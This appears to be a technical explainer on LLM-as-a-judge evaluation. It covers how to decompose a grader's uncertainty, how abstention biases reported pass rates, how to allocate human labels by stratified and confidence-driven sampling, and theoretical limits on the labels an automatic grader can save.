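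Let $p_x$ be the distribution of labels that a pool of raters would give item $x$. Its entropy $H(p_x)$ is the aleatoric uncertainty, and further labels do not reduce it. Nobody observes $p_x$ directly, so an operator can only hold a belief about it, with mean $m_x$. Epistemic uncertainty is the doubt about $p_x$ itself, and it shrinks as labels arrive. If $y$ is the label that the next randomly chosen rater would give, then

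$$H(m_x) = \mathbb{E}[H(p_x)] + I(y; p_x).$$

The entropy of the predicted labels is therefore the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts. The table gives both parts in bits for two yes/no items, each with a 50% predicted chance of yes. The evidence is equivalent to 20 labels for one item and two for the other.

| Evidence so far | Total entropy | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 yes, 10 no | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
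| 1 yes, 1 no | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

Entropy ranks these two items equally, although a new label would be far more informative for the second. For the first, an expert's label would probably just add one more vote to a dispute. The simple form of Chow's rule assumes that the reviewer never errs, but when reviewers are evenly split on an item, a single reviewer matches the majority only about half the time.

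### Estimating the two parts

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, estimates both parts from the grader's prediction and any labels already collected:

1. The grader predicts how the raters' labels would divide, for example 60% "entailment", 30% "neutral" and 10% "contradiction".
2. A number called the trust, $\lambda$, says how many real labels this prediction is worth. With a trust of 5, it becomes 3, 1.5 and 0.5 imaginary labels.
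3. Real labels are added to the imaginary ones. Four for "entailment" and one for "neutral" bring the totals to 7, 2.5 and 0.5.
4. Dividing by the overall total of 10 gives the new prediction $m_x$, which is 70%, 25% and 5%.

The totals $\alpha_j$ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe a belief about unknown proportions. With $\alpha_0$ for their sum and $\psi$ for the digamma function, the aleatoric part is

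$$\mathbb{E}[H(p_x)] = \psi(\alpha_0+1) - \sum_j m_{x,j}\,\psi(\alpha_j+1),$$

and the epistemic part is whatever remains of the total entropy. A regression sets the trust for each item, using features such as how much the prediction changes when the prompt is reworded and how similar the item is to labelled ones. It learns from ordinary labels and leaves the grader unchanged.

The model also gives the expected reduction in squared error from one more label, which is $G/(\alpha_0+1)^2$, where $G = 1-\sum_j m_{x,j}^2$. If two items have the same prediction but total evidence $\alpha_0$ of 5 and 15, the expected reduction from labeling the first is $(16/6)^2$, or about seven, times that from labeling the second.

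### Dice with known odds

The true label distribution of a human pool is never known exactly, so Lail first tested the method on 500 three-sided dice with known biases, where each roll stood for one rater's label. GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of each die, predicted how 100 rolls would split among the three sides, and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

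| Description of the die | Average error | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Directional | 0.34 or 0.41 | 59.1 |
| Nearly complete | 0.007 | 14.8 |

(The paper gives two different errors for the directional descriptions.)

A threshold on this confidence would have accepted many of the worst predictions and sent most of the best ones to an expert. The confidence of 90.9 may be reasonable, since a die with no description is usually fair, but that doesn't explain a confidence of 14.8 in predictions that were almost exactly right.

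The two estimated parts worked much better. The epistemic part had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and 0.08 with the true spread of the rolls. The aleatoric part had a rank correlation of −0.12 with the error and 0.45 with the spread. As the number of revealed rolls rose from zero to ten, the average epistemic part fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the aleatoric part hardly changed.

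However, the regression was given which of the four kinds of description each die had, and this strongly indicates how good the prediction is. Total entropy also had a correlation of 0.57 with the error, and the dice data were too noisy to show whether either ranking would be better for choosing which items humans should label.

### A hundred annotators per item

For that comparison, Lail used ChaosNLI, which has 3,113 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people. The grader again predicted the distribution of labels. Lail used half of each item's labels to fit the model and to stand in for purchased labels, and the other half to measure the error. Items started with zero to ten labels. Each rule then chose a tenth of the items (311) to receive expert labels.

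| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Highest estimated value of one label | 12.7 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the grader's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Epistemic ranking removed 83% more error than entropy for the same number of labels, and entropy did no better than chance. But choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well as epistemic ranking, with a difference of 0.7 (95% interval −6.3 to 7.1). Lail's planned headline comparison, which used the value of one label, was inconclusive.

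The tie arose because the regression gave nearly every prediction the same trust, equivalent to about five labels, so differences in total evidence came mostly from the label counts. When a grader flags a fresh batch, no item has human labels yet, so label counts can't rank the items. Epistemic ranking would then depend entirely on differences in trust, the part of the method that the ChaosNLI experiment barely tested. If every item had equal evidence, epistemic ranking would choose nearly the same items as entropy.

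An operator could still use the count rule after a first round of labelling. If three experts have already disagreed on one item and nobody has labelled another, it is usually more useful to get the next label for the unlabelled item.

### How abstention changes a reported score

Many evaluations need an average score more than they need a correct verdict on every item. Suppose a grader judges 1,000 outputs from one system. It accepts its verdicts on 700 of them, 80% of which pass, and flags the other 300, of which 40% would truly pass. If the accepted verdicts are right, the system's true pass rate is

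$$0.7 \times 0.80 + 0.3 \times 0.40 = 0.68.$$

Dropping the flagged outputs gives a pass rate of 80%. In general, dropping them overstates the pass rate by the flagged share times the difference in pass rates between accepted and flagged outputs, which here is 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12. A lower error rate among accepted verdicts does not remove this bias.

The bias can also reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose a second system has 100 flagged outputs, again with a 40% pass rate, and 78% of its other 900 outputs pass. Its true pass rate is about 74%, six points above the first system's. Without the flagged outputs, it scores 78% and the first system scores 80%, because more of the first system's weak answers were removed. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, warn of this problem when abstention is related to the evaluated model's performance.

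*MM-JudgeBias* excludes items that the grader marks "N/A" from its scores, but reports their share separately. That share at least limits how wrong a pass rate can be. In the first example, 560 outputs pass for certain and another 300 might, so the true rate is between 56% and 86%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives these bounds for partly checked outputs. The gap between them equals the unchecked share, so if the grader abstains on half the items, the bounds are 50 percentage points apart and of little use.

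Counting the grader's uncertain verdicts instead of dropping them also biases the reported pass rate. If a grader passes 95% of good outputs and fails 70% of bad ones, it reports a pass rate of 0.68 × 0.95 + 0.32 × 0.30 = 74% for the first system, whose true rate is 68%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the direction of this bias depends on the true rate. This grader would overstate the pass rate of any system whose true rate is below about 86% and understate it for any system above that.

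With both error rates known, the operator can solve for the true rate: (0.742 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.68. Estimating the error rates requires human labels, and rates measured on one system's outputs may not hold for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured one minus the sum of the two error rates, which is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, this value was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In this case study, the harder of two, using labels from one model's answers to correct both models' scores made the better model appear worse with high confidence.

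### Sampling from both groups

The opposite mistake is to label only flagged items and treat them as typical, which would put the first system at 40%. Even a weak correlation between an item's outcome and its chance of review causes harmful bias. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which this correlation was only 0.029 when people had labelled 5% of the items. By a standard identity, the bias is the correlation times $\sqrt{0.95/0.05}$ times the standard deviation of the outcome, or about 6 percentage points for a pass rate of 68%. A larger labelling budget did not remove the bias in that experiment.

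The repair is to draw items at random within each group and weight each group by its size. If people label 60 of the 300 flagged outputs and 24 pass, the flagged group contributes 0.3 × 0.40 to the score, as before. The standard error from this part is

$$0.3\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{60}} = 0.019,$$

or 1.9 points. (It is 1.7 points after allowing for the fact that 60 is a fifth of the whole group.)

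The accepted outputs also need a sample of human labels, because confident errors never appear among the flagged ones. Suppose people check 40 of the 700 accepted outputs and find two that the grader passed but should have failed. The accepted pass rate then drops from 80% to 75%, and the overall estimate from 68% to 64.5%. This check contributes a standard error of 2.4 points, for a total of 3.1. Labeling 100 outputs drawn at random from the full set, without using the grader, would give a standard error of 4.8 points.

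The formula can understate the uncertainty left by a small audit of accepted verdicts. If people agree with all 40 audited verdicts, it gives this part a standard error of zero. But by the Clopper–Pearson bound, up to 7.2% of the accepted verdicts could still be wrong, which would change the overall score by up to 5 points.

The best split of a fixed budget gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of the quantity people still have to measure in that group. In the example, this means labeling about 49 flagged outputs and 51 accepted ones, which lowers the total standard error only from 3.1 to 3.0 points.

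A bad split of labels between groups can make an estimate much less accurate. Choi and colleagues estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, from 200 labels, with the questions grouped by the model's stated confidence. Giving every group the same number of labels gave a typical error of 4.56 points. Labeling in proportion to group size cut it to 2.46 points, and the best possible split to 2.41. A plain random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points, so even with a good split, grouping by confidence saved only about a fifth of the labels.

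### Letting confidence set the chance of review

Two groups are a coarse use of a confidence score. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, give each item its own chance of review. Their method, confidence-driven inference, has four steps:

1. A language model labels every item and states its confidence.
2. As human labels arrive, a second model learns to predict the squared error of the first one's label from its stated confidence.
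3. Each item $i$ gets a probability of human review, $\pi_i$, in proportion to the square root of its predicted squared error.
4. For an average score, the estimate combines the model's labels $\hat H_i$ with the human labels $H_i$:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{\text{all } i}\hat H_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{reviewed } i}\frac{H_i-\lambda \hat H_i}{\pi_i}.$$

The second sum covers only the items that people reviewed. An item with a 20% chance of review stands for five items like it, so its correction counts five times. The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0, which ignores the language model's labels, to 1, which uses them fully. (It is unrelated to Lail's trust.)

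With $\lambda = 1$ and the same chance of human review for every item, the estimator becomes ordinary prediction-powered inference, which averages the model's labels over all items and adds the average human correction on the reviewed items. The sampling scheme is valid for any known review probabilities above zero. If accepted items have no chance of review, no formula can recover the errors among them.

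This use of labels reverses the earlier advice about disagreement, because contested items should get more review. An expert can't settle an item on which the raters split evenly, but its outcome varies a lot, and that variation adds to the error of the average. The squared error in step 3 includes both kinds of uncertainty, so it gives contested items a higher chance of review.

Gligorić and colleagues tested the method on labels for politeness, stance and political bias in text, with GPT-4o as the annotator and 500 human labels on average. The table gives the gain in effective sample size, so 30% means 500 labels were as good as 650. The last column shows how often a nominal 90% interval computed from GPT-4o's labels alone contained the true value.

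| Quantity | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, uniform review | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and similar words on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Stance on global warming | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% | 90% |

The last two rows are closest to a pass rate, and the confidence scores added little there. The uniform version also fixed $\lambda$ at 1 while the confidence-driven one tuned it, so some of the gain in every row may come from the tuning.

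The method can work with badly calibrated confidence, because it learns the relation between confidence and error from human labels. An uninformative signal is a bigger problem. Tuning $\lambda$ guards against bad labels from the language model, but a poor choice of review probabilities can still make the estimate worse than one from uniform sampling.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found that simpler designs are hard to beat. They grouped items into ten bins by the grader's score, took human labels in proportion to the size of each bin and averaged them. Adding the best fixed correction from the grader's scores reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5% in their main tests. Sending more labels to the uncertain bins sometimes helped more, but it increased the error when human labels varied a lot among items with confident scores.

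One adaptive method beat uniform sampling on 18 of 19 question-answering systems, but beat the proportional design on only four. Lower error for each system also did not always improve the selection of the best one. An operator without strong evidence about the confidence signal should therefore probably start with proportional sampling.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) estimates a separate average for each demographic group of raters and sends more labels to the groups that the model predicts worst. This measures some of the disagreement that a single overall average would omit. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) also accounts for the cost of the automatic grader, and reports its largest savings where items vary a lot in difficulty.

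### How many labels a grader can save

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on these savings for yes/no scores when people label items at random. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true outcomes. However many verdicts the grader supplies, no unbiased estimate can make one human label worth more than

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels. If the grader's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the pass rate of the model under evaluation, then $\rho^2$ is at most one half and $\tau$ at most 2. A grader no better at its job than the model is at its own can therefore save at most half the labels.

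If a model gets 900 of 1,000 items right, the number of human labels saved depends on which 100 items the grader misjudges.

| The grader's 100 errors | $\rho^2$ | 100 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| It fails 100 good outputs | 0.44 | 180 |
| It fails 50 good outputs and passes 50 bad ones | 0.20 | 125 |
| It passes all 100 bad outputs | – | 100 |

The third LLM grader agrees with people 90% of the time but provides no information, because it passes everything. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't guarantee any saving in human labels. As the model's accuracy approaches 100% and the grader's accuracy matches it, the value in the first row approaches the limit of 200.

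In tests on MMLU, an earlier multiple-choice benchmark, and on MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2 except when strong graders judged a much weaker model. Using the grader's probability instead of its yes/no verdict helped somewhat, but a similar limit applies. Exceeding that limit requires a grader that is better at judging than the model is at answering. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 4.

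Choi and colleagues measured the saving in human labels with newer models and a different method, which uses those labels only to estimate the grader's two error rates. Of 56 pairs of grader and model on MMLU-Pro, only six needed fewer human labels than a plain random sample. The best pair was GPT-5.5 grading the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, where each human label was as informative as 1.45 labels from a random sample. Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as a random sample. These figures are optimistic because they leave out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to label.

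The savings formula also helps set the budget. A team that wants the precision of 500 labels needs 350 if $\rho^2$ is 0.3. If a small pilot suggests 0.5 when the true value is 0.3, the team will collect only 250 labels and get the precision of about 357. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) warns about such optimistic pilots, but also notes that a grader with modest predictive value still saves some labels.

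The proof of the limit assumes random sampling, so choosing items by confidence can do better overall. But the same formula applies within the flagged group if people sample from it at random. A good uncertainty signal flags the items on which the grader's verdicts are least reliable, so those verdicts correlate weakly with human labels. The grader can therefore replace few human labels in the flagged group, and most of the saving has to come from the accepted items.
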